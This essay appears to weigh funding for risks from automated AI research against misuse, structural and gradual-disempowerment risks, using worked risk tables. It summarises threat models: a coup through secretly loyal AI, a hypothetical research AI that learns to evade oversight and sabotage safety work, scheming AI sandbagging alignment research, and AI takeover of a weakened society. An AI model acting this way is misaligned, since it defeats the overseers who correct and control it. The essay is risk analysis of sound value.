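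Cheaper and more flexible gene synthesis would let people with less expertise make a pathogen. A much larger industrial base could build much larger nuclear arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that ten billion insect-sized drones, more than one for each person on Earth, would fit in one large aircraft hangar. They take the volume of a box measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres to be 16 cubic centimetres when it is 32, so the drones would need about one and a quarter hangars, but this doesn't affect their point.

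New technology could also make governments more willing to use the weapons they already have. A state that expects its rival to build a working missile defence may be tempted to strike first, while its own missiles are still a deterrent.

Two things weaken this mechanism. Progress would be uneven, because AI can speed up mathematics and simulation more than work that needs slow or expensive experiments, so a pathogen that needs laboratory testing may arrive later than a new way to attack computers. Research would also produce defences, such as better detection of new diseases and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air.

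Faster invention also raises the risk per year more than it raises the total risk. If dangerous inventions carry a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year for a century, the total risk is about 18 per cent. The total is about the same if those inventions arrive in ten years and carry a risk of 2 per cent a year. Speed adds to the total only if having less time makes people handle each invention worse.

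### Less time to respond

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this. If everything in history had sped up equally, they write, the same events would simply have happened faster. The danger comes from what doesn't speed up, mainly human thought and the timetables of institutions. They imagine the last hundred years of events squeezed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

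The acceleration so far is much smaller. Stix and colleagues give an example in which a company's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI raises this to nine times. Since nine is three times three, the company makes two years' progress in one, although they call this tripling the rate of progress. This is close to the speed-up METR later estimated for Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks. If an agency took a year to write a rule, AI would make two years' progress in the meantime. That is a handicap, but a much smaller one than having to settle a nuclear crisis in 31 hours.

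Governments may also start late because they can't see what is happening. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mostly apply when a company releases a system to outsiders, and that companies have to disclose very little about the systems they use internally. By Anthropic's own account, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's research and development work by August 2026. Stix and colleagues argue that if better software drives an intelligence explosion, outsiders won't see the usual signs, such as huge purchases of chips.

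The legal gap may be narrower than it looks. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills, and found that many define "deploying" an AI system broadly enough to cover a company's use of its own models. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, defines it as using a high-risk system. Many of the other texts were only proposals, but they suggest legislators could require companies to report internal use without inventing a new kind of law.

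### Power inside one company

The link between automated research and a seizure of power is more direct. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how it could happen:

1. One company automates AI research first, and its models pull far ahead of everyone else's.
2. It replaces its researchers with AI systems, so only a few executives still have access to the best models.
3. An executive tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on.
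4. The army buys drones or command software that these systems designed.
5. The executive orders them to seize the government.

Someone plotting a coup wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. At present the plan would probably fail at the third step, building a secret loyalty into a leading model. That takes a lot of technical work, and colleagues would be likely to notice unless automation had replaced them.

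Automating AI research also weakens a less visible check on AI companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers can refuse to work for irresponsible companies, but will lose most of this influence once AI does their jobs. The letter that more than 1,300 employees signed in July 2026 had influence partly because their employers still needed them.

Forethought also describes coups that don't depend on automated AI research. A president could replace civil servants with AI systems that obey only him, or an army could hastily buy robots that put one commander's orders above the law. Governments might merge the leading AI projects for security reasons, which would concentrate power just as effectively. All of these need AI far more capable than today's, but it could arrive gradually. Forethought's suggested remedies would help whether AI advances quickly or gradually. They include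 buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

### Weaker oversight

Companies may lose the ability to oversee their own research well before anyone plots a coup. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists several ways this could happen. AI systems may produce results that people find hard to follow, such as proofs in unfamiliar mathematics. Staff who no longer do the work themselves may miss errors, and people under time pressure get careless.

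Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that a company has told to improve AI research. It cuts training costs, so the company gives it more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. Whenever it evades one, the research goes better, so training rewards the evasion along with the result. Over time the system learns to gather resources and avoid scrutiny whatever its task. It might also sabotage the safety research that could expose it. Each step relies on an ordinary incentive, and none requires an intelligence explosion.

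This mechanism multiplies fewer risks than the other mechanisms do. Weak oversight inside a company makes loss of control more likely and secret loyalties easier to hide. It does much less to help a terrorist who designs a pathogen with a model that anyone can download.

### Multiplying solutions

Automated research could multiply solutions as well as dangers. In the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up work on capabilities and another in which it speeds up work on safety. He thinks disaster is likely if the capabilities loop accelerates rapidly while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers.

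Suppose a company would need ten years at today's pace to build a dangerous system, and safety researchers would also need ten years to develop the methods to make it safe. If automation speeds up capability work tenfold and safety work fivefold, the system arrives after one year and the safety methods after two. If safety work speeds up twentyfold instead, the methods are ready after six months. In this example, whether automation helps or harms depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

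Carlsmith therefore wants AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that people could build this more easily than an aligned superintelligence, and then use it to help with the harder task. He sets three conditions:

- People must be able to tell good alignment research from bad.
- Either the AI systems must not be scheming, or people must be able to get good, safe work out of them anyway.
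- Companies must provide enough time, data, staff and computing power.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or by formal proof. Conceptual research is harder, because people can check it only by thinking about it, and philosophy's record of reaching agreement that way is poor. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

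Safety work is most likely to fall behind on the first condition. Much capability research aims to raise a number, such as a test score, which is easy to check. Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies needing to solve many evaluation problems for commercial reasons, but he worries that the solutions could come too late in an intelligence explosion. If AI systems are scheming, they might also do good work on capabilities but hold back on safety.

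Carlsmith thinks failure on any of the three conditions is plausible, and that holding back capabilities remains extremely important. He still considers the attempt essential, because we can't count on the problem being easy, AI taking a long time to arrive, or governments agreeing on a long pause. His argument is a good reason to prepare for automated safety research but a weaker reason to welcome automation in general, since commercial pressure favours the capabilities loop.

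### What a common cause is worth

Suppose three separate pathways to catastrophe carry risks of 2, 3 and 5 per cent, and automated research doubles each risk. A funder could reduce the multiplier by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8, or reduce the largest risk by a fifth.

| Pathway | Without automation | With automation | Multiplier cut by a tenth | Largest pathway cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 4% | 3.6% | 4% |
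| Second | 3% | 6% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Third | 5% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Approximate total | 10% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, because more than one catastrophe could happen. If the pathways are independent, the total with automation is 18.8 per cent, and either measure lowers it to about 17 per cent.

So the two measures do equal good, and the funder should choose the cheaper one. Reducing the multiplier has the advantage of lowering the risk from every pathway. To match a cut of a tenth in the multiplier, the funder would have to reduce the 3 per cent pathway by a third or the 2 per cent pathway by half. But a cut of a tenth is harder than it sounds, because moving the multiplier from 2 to 1.8 means preventing 2 of the 10 points of risk that automation adds in this example, or a fifth.

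The comparison also assumes that automation is certain to multiply the other risks. If it doesn't, cutting the multiplier achieves nothing, while cutting the largest pathway by a fifth still removes one point of risk. The next table shows the average reduction for different chances that automation doubles the risks. The last column shows how many times as much effort the pathway cut must take as the multiplier cut for the two to be equally worthwhile.

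| Chance that the multiplier operates | Multiplier cut by a tenth | Largest pathway cut by a fifth | Times as cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | 1.1 points | 5.5 |
| 24% | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 2.6 |
| 40% | 0.8 points | 1.4 points | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.3 |
| 100% | 2 points | 2 points | 1 |

The right row depends on how automated research would increase the risk. Weapons research at ten times the normal pace probably needs a fast takeoff, and a planner might now put the chance of one at about 40 per cent once AI research is fully automated. Oversight can weaken even with ordinary automation, so its row is much nearer the bottom. CSET reports that some observers see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. For anyone who agrees with them, the top row applies to every risk.

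The multiplier also makes direct work on the other risks more valuable. In the example, cutting the largest pathway by a fifth removes one point of risk without automation and two points with it. Anyone convinced that automated research will double the danger of an engineered pandemic should therefore be willing to pay twice as much to cut that danger by the same proportion. Defenders of the focus use the multiplier to argue for work on automated research, but it supports work on vaccines and protective equipment just as much.

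### Which work reduces the multiplier

Much of the work on automated research would leave most of the multiplier in place. A monitor that catches scheming research agents reduces the risk of losing control but gives health agencies no extra time to prepare for a new pathogen. If automation triples the risk from the 5 per cent pathway and leaves the other two unchanged, the total is again 20 per cent. Reducing the multiplier would then not lower the risk from the other two pathways, which may be the ones critics care about.

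Slowing the whole process would affect more of the pathways, as would giving governments a clear view of it, if they used the extra warning. These measures fit the defence best, but of the three large Coefficient Giving grants that come closest to automated research, only Epoch AI's pays mainly for tracking progress. The grants to Resolution and Redwood could be excellent, but the case for them has to rest mainly on how much they reduce the danger of misaligned AI.

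It is also unclear how easily anyone could slow automated research. Some scientists want a red line that forbids AI systems to improve themselves without human approval. Several of the 25 researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define a useful one. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. IFP supports some preparation for pacing, but acknowledges that people understand the risks less well than the progress towards automation. Reporting rules would disrupt research much less than a pause, so they are easier to justify even if automation increases other risks only slightly.

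Some measures could also lower one risk while raising another. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of merging AI development into a single project, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would put power in fewer hands. Suppose a merger lowers the multiplier on the 5 per cent pathway from 2 to 1.5 and raises it on the 3 per cent pathway from 2 to 3. A funder who looked only at misaligned AI would count the merger as a success, even though the total rises from 20 to 20.5 per cent.

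MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up software progress now could make an intelligence explosion less abrupt, because fewer improvements would be left to find when it began. Others who want to reduce the multiplier would slow software progress instead. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea is wrong, acting on it would bring the danger closer, and the field would have funded the acceleration.

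### Problems that can't wait

One popular plan is to concentrate on alignment and let aligned superintelligence solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the prospect of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they reject this plan as a general rule. They agree that some work can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now.

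Other problems will arrive before AI can solve them. A person who uses AI to seize power may do it with systems well short of superintelligence, and will then control any later systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI systems could take over more easily with the help of powerful people.

Some opportunities will also disappear. Neither the United States nor China can be sure of reaching superintelligence first, so each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resources superintelligence makes available to a one-in-five chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. Countries may also agree on new rules for outer space around 2027, and the last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. An AI adviser that could draft a better treaty in 2032 would be too late for the 2027 negotiations.

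These examples support direct work on concentration of power, weapons and international agreements, even for someone who is sure that an explosion is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the wider set of problems alarmingly neglected. They also argue that much of the preparation would waste little effort if no explosion came, for example a promise to add safeguards only if tests reveal a dangerous capability. That is true of such a promise, but someone who had spent a career on the ownership of asteroids would have wasted more.

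### Risks that multiply one another

Risks can also amplify each other without automated research. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow, that no single actor dominates the world, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. In this scenario, AI still causes several kinds of harm at once, and together they do much more damage than they would separately.

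Bales argues that some harms make others worse by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and leave governments less able to act. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what had gone wrong. A cyberattack that a well-functioning state would contain in a week might then do lasting harm.

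If this is right, a weak society is also a common cause, and it operates at any speed of takeoff. Suppose social weakness always multiplies the risk from the three pathways by 1.5, raising the total from 10 to 15 per cent, and there is a 40 per cent chance that automation doubles it to 30 per cent. Cutting the social multiplier by a tenth removes 1.5 percentage points if automation has no effect and 3 if it doubles the risk, or 2.1 on average. Cutting the automation multiplier by a tenth removes 3 points only if automation doubles the risk, or 1.2 on average.

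The figures of 1.5 and 2 are both guesses. Bales gives no estimate and aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He also chooses to focus on how things could go wrong, so he mostly leaves aside the ways AI could make governments more capable or computer systems more secure. Making a whole society more resilient may also be harder than inspecting a handful of AI companies. But people who defend the focus on automated research by pointing to a common cause should compare that cause with this one, which they rarely do.

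Misuse and structural risks can also make an AI takeover more likely. Bales argues that a society in crisis would be easier for AI systems to take over. If people had already handed much of their power to AI, the systems would need less skill to seize the rest, and a divided public would be slower to recognise the attempt and agree on how to stop it. Some work on misuse and structural risk therefore counts as work against an AI takeover, just as work on automated research counts as work on misuse and structural risk.

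## What underinvestment costs if takeoff is slow

Suppose AI companies automate most of their research by 2030, but progress continues at roughly its 2026 pace because good ideas get harder to find, experiments still need scarce chips, and AI keeps failing at a few tasks that research depends on. Over the next fifteen years, AI spreads through hospitals, banks, armies and ministries, and models that anyone can download overtake today's best private models.

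In this world, people live with the other dangers of capable AI for much longer than they would in a fast takeoff.

### Years of exposure

If the chance that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in fifteen years is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁵). If a fast takeoff ended the period after two years, the risk up to that point would be only about 2 per cent, though the takeoff would bring dangers of its own.

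The next table shows what happens if better defences halve the yearly risk, depending on when they are ready.

| When the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5% | Risk over 15 years |
|---|---|
| At the start | 7.2% |
| After 5 years | 9.6% |
| After 10 years | 11.8% |
| Never | 14.0% |

Starting five years late adds 2.3 percentage points to the total risk. A planner could still make up for that delay by cutting the remaining yearly risk by three quarters instead of half. After about seven and a half years, even a perfect defence couldn't make up for the delay, because the accumulated risk would already be more than 7.2 per cent. People wouldn't notice this loss if they had been lucky until then.

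The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the real rate would change as models improved and defenders learned. The example also assumes that the total risk grows with each year that passes, as it would if a few people every year were willing to use a weapon they could get. If the risk came from each new invention instead, a slow takeoff would only spread the same total over more years.

### Attacks on computers

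AI can already do serious damage to computer systems without any takeoff. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it spent five months building. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way through (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AI Security Institute, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs for the three OpenAI models.

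| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. In April, the institute had reported that a model had succeeded for the first time on an easier network, one that was small and weakly defended. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its test networks before.

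Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists large gaps in the test. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, which had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence about moving through a network from inside than about breaking in or avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or better prompting, so the improvement between models may be smaller than it looks.

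In September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help attackers more than defenders for a while, but nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software written for security testing, often with cheap open models.

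This makes some work against misuse urgent at any speed of takeoff. A hospital with an unprotected login needs to secure it now, whether or not AI research speeds up explosively by 2030. But the NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Much of the missing work is therefore routine maintenance, and an alignment researcher who switched to it might add little. Funding hospitals and town councils to do it would probably help more.

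### Pathogens

The evidence on biological misuse is less alarming, but also older. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, while the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

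Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

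When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others would finish the core tasks.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes, or about the models of late 2026. A real attacker would have a harder task in one respect, because they would have to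 find the laboratory and materials that the organisers supplied.

Even a modest effect could matter over fifteen years. Suppose the chance of a deliberate pandemic is 0.2 per cent a year without AI, and AI raises it by the same factor as it raises success on these tasks. The chance over fifteen years then rises from 3 per cent to about 4 per cent if that factor is 1.4, and to about 7.5 per cent if it is 2.6. Both assumptions are guesses, and the trial can't show whether help with laboratory tasks would lead to more attacks.

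The trial gives no reason to treat novices with AI as an emergency in 2025. But some defences against pandemics take years to build, so a funder who waits for a trial with a clear positive result may start too late. These defences would also work against natural outbreaks, which strengthens the case for funding them early.

### Who already pays for protection

Defenders of the focus on automated research can reply, with some good evidence, that companies and governments already spend money to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also watches high-risk accounts more closely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented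 rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

These safeguards cover only a company's own models, and an attacker can use someone else's. If the best open models stay about seven months behind the leaders, which is roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate for the best Chinese models, an attacker could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027. The safeguards would then have given defenders a little over half a year. That time is valuable if hospitals and software makers use it, but afterwards the safeguards can't protect them from attackers who use the open model.

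Pandemic defence also involves much that an AI company can't supply. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers controls on AI models and synthetic DNA sales, as well as detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, responding to them and strengthening supply chains. Most of these need a government, and voters seldom reward a government for preventing an outbreak they never see.

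Nobody has worked out how much of the danger current spending covers. As a way to begin, Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government make insurers put a price on the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a way for people to lose control of their future that, unlike misuse, requires no attacker, and that requires no sudden advance in AI. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on their cooperation. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If a government treats them badly enough, they can strike, leave or refuse orders.

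AI could remove this dependence step by step. A company replaces some of its staff because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxes from companies that run AI, so it has more reason to listen to them and less reason to listen to ordinary people. Officials use AI to draft rules that nobody else has time to read. People still vote, but they get their news from AI systems and have less to bargain with between elections. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, and a country or company that refuses may fall behind.

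The changes also reinforce each other. Wealth buys political influence, politicians write the rules that determine who gets wealthy, and both wealth and politics shape what people read and believe. People would normally use the government to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the government, but they could be losing influence over all three at once. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

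*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI takes over so many jobs that people can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that most prevention would have to happen where society adopts AI, for example by making sure people's needs are met. A company that perfectly aligned its models would leave much of this problem unsolved, because an AI that faithfully serves an employer will help the employer replace its staff.

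One objection is that people can keep power without doing paid work. Pensioners produce little, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them. But in those democracies, other people staff the courts, police and army. It is less clear that a vote would protect anyone if AI did those jobs too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. This assumption is a serious weakness. Mass unemployment would leave companies short of customers, and angry voters might elect a government that restricts AI. Either could stop the process long before people had lost all influence. These possible interruptions make a permanent loss of influence less likely, but they depend on conditions getting bad enough to provoke a reaction while people still have the power to react.

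It is also hard to say what a donor should fund. Kulveit and colleagues call for research, better data, international coordination, wide-ranging regulation and major changes to society, which is closer to a political programme than a list of grants. They make a good case that the mechanism is possible, but they don't show how likely it is or how much funding would reduce that likelihood. A donor could fund research into those questions and early trials of ways to keep human officials in charge of important decisions.

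### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, describes a world without an intelligence explosion. By "normal" they mean that people should think of AI as a tool humans can control, not as a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In their account, after researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. In areas where mistakes can kill, they expect this last stage to lag decades behind the technology.

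They therefore favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm, over trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is meant for marketing or fraud, so they would put much of the defence outside the model, in email filters and bank checks. They take misuse and the concentration of power seriously, so the essay does not support the idea that a slow takeoff would be safe.

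*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses. Among other things, it denies that AI will spread slowly, that there are firm limits on how fast AI can improve, and that people can control very powerful AI without aligning it. It also objects to setting some dangers aside as speculative. The disagreement about how fast AI can improve is mostly about whether takeoff will be slow. How quickly AI spreads also affects how dangerous a slow takeoff would be.

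*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) gives the critics some support on that point. It finds that AI is quickly becoming essential to American critical infrastructure, and that operators are adopting it faster than anyone can protect against the risks. If that is right, safety-critical industries aren't waiting decades to adopt AI. A slow takeoff would then expose power grids and water systems to AI failures for many years, with operators less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

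Others dislike the label. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects the essay is popular because people want it to be true. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, points out that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post's author finds it odd to call this normal. Such a future is also close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since a chief executive who only approves an AI system's decisions has given up much of the control that makes AI a tool. Someone can therefore expect a slow takeoff for Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons and still worry about gradual disempowerment.

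By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had moved a little towards their critics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by AI agents. The three still think human and organisational change will set the pace, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part today.

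They were announcing a new organisation to work on these problems, so they had a reason to stress the neglect, and they give no spending figures. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people have detailed plans for building and aligning powerful AI but hardly any for helping society absorb it. The claim is more believable for institutions than for computer security, which is already a large industry.

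### Losses that later money can't repair

If takeoff is slow, a field that has neglected other risks can change course. Money is easiest to move, and a donor who saved it may have more to give. People take longer to move. A biologist who left to work on AI oversight could return in a month, but someone who never trained as a biologist would need years. The biologist's old team may also have broken up, and knowledge that nobody wrote down may have been lost.

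Physical defences fall somewhere in between. A government that buys masks and air filters in 2032 instead of 2027 will probably pay less, and some of what it would have bought in 2027 would have expired by then. But waiting makes sense only if no pandemic begins first, because these supplies are hard to buy once every other country wants them too.

Institutions are probably the hardest to repair. Parliament can set up a new regulator in a year or two, though work that must be done in sequence takes longer. The bigger problem is that people who gain from a weak regulator will use those gains to keep it weak. If a few AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes, a law to limit their power will be much harder to pass than ten years earlier. The harm from delay therefore depends more on whether anyone still has the power to order the repair than on how long it takes.

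The field could also lose public credibility, as Ord warned. By Kokotajlo's own forecast, 2028 will probably pass without AI that matches top experts, but much of the public will remember only the year he gave. People who stop trusting the field may also ignore its warnings about pathogens, even though those don't depend on the same forecast. Being right about a pandemic could restore the field's reputation, but it would help very few people if officials had already ignored the warning.

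### Which mistake is worse

The opposite mistake is to neglect automated research and then face a fast takeoff. Many people think this is far worse because only a fast takeoff could do permanent harm. If so, that could justify a very uneven split of the money. In the two-world model, with a 40 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, giving automated research 80 per cent of the budget was justified only if that work was worth six times as much as other work.

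The following example, in which every figure is invented, shows how much depends on the claim. Suppose neglecting automated research would add 5 percentage points to the chance of an AI takeover in a fast takeoff. Suppose also that neglecting misuse for five years of a slow takeoff would add 2.3 points to the chance of a catastrophe, as in the earlier table, and that one in ten of those catastrophes would be permanent. Finally, suppose neglecting structural risk would add 2 points to the chance that people permanently lose their influence.

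| Harm that counts | Added by neglect in a fast takeoff | Added by neglect in a slow takeoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover and any misuse catastrophe | 5 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 |
| Takeover and permanent misuse catastrophes | 5 points | 0.23 points | 22 |
| The same, plus permanent loss of influence | 5 points | 2.23 points | 2.2 |

Only the middle row reaches a ratio of six. Someone who cares only about permanent harm and thinks gradual change can't cause it has a strong case for putting most of the money into automated research. That case is much weaker if gradual disempowerment is even moderately likely and early work would help prevent it. The right split therefore depends more on whether Kulveit and colleagues' argument is correct than on the precise rate of cyberattacks.

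Defenders of the focus on automated AI research have a stronger argument about time. If takeoff is slow, a funder who has neglected misuse can move money to it the next year, and will learn from smaller disasters along the way where the money is needed. If an intelligence explosion lasts eight months, nobody can train new researchers or set up a government office before it ends. This is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff first, though an unprepared society might still get through one safely, since companies have their own reasons to oversee their systems.

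But the advantage in a slow takeoff exists only if the field changes course. Someone who expects an explosion within three years can hold that view in 2027, 2030 and 2033, and each year's delay will look small. The 2.3-point figure applies if the neglect ends after five years. If it lasts for all fifteen, the added risk is 6.8 points, more than the 5 points from neglecting automated research in a fast takeoff. A funder could guard against this by deciding now what evidence, by what date, would make it move the money.
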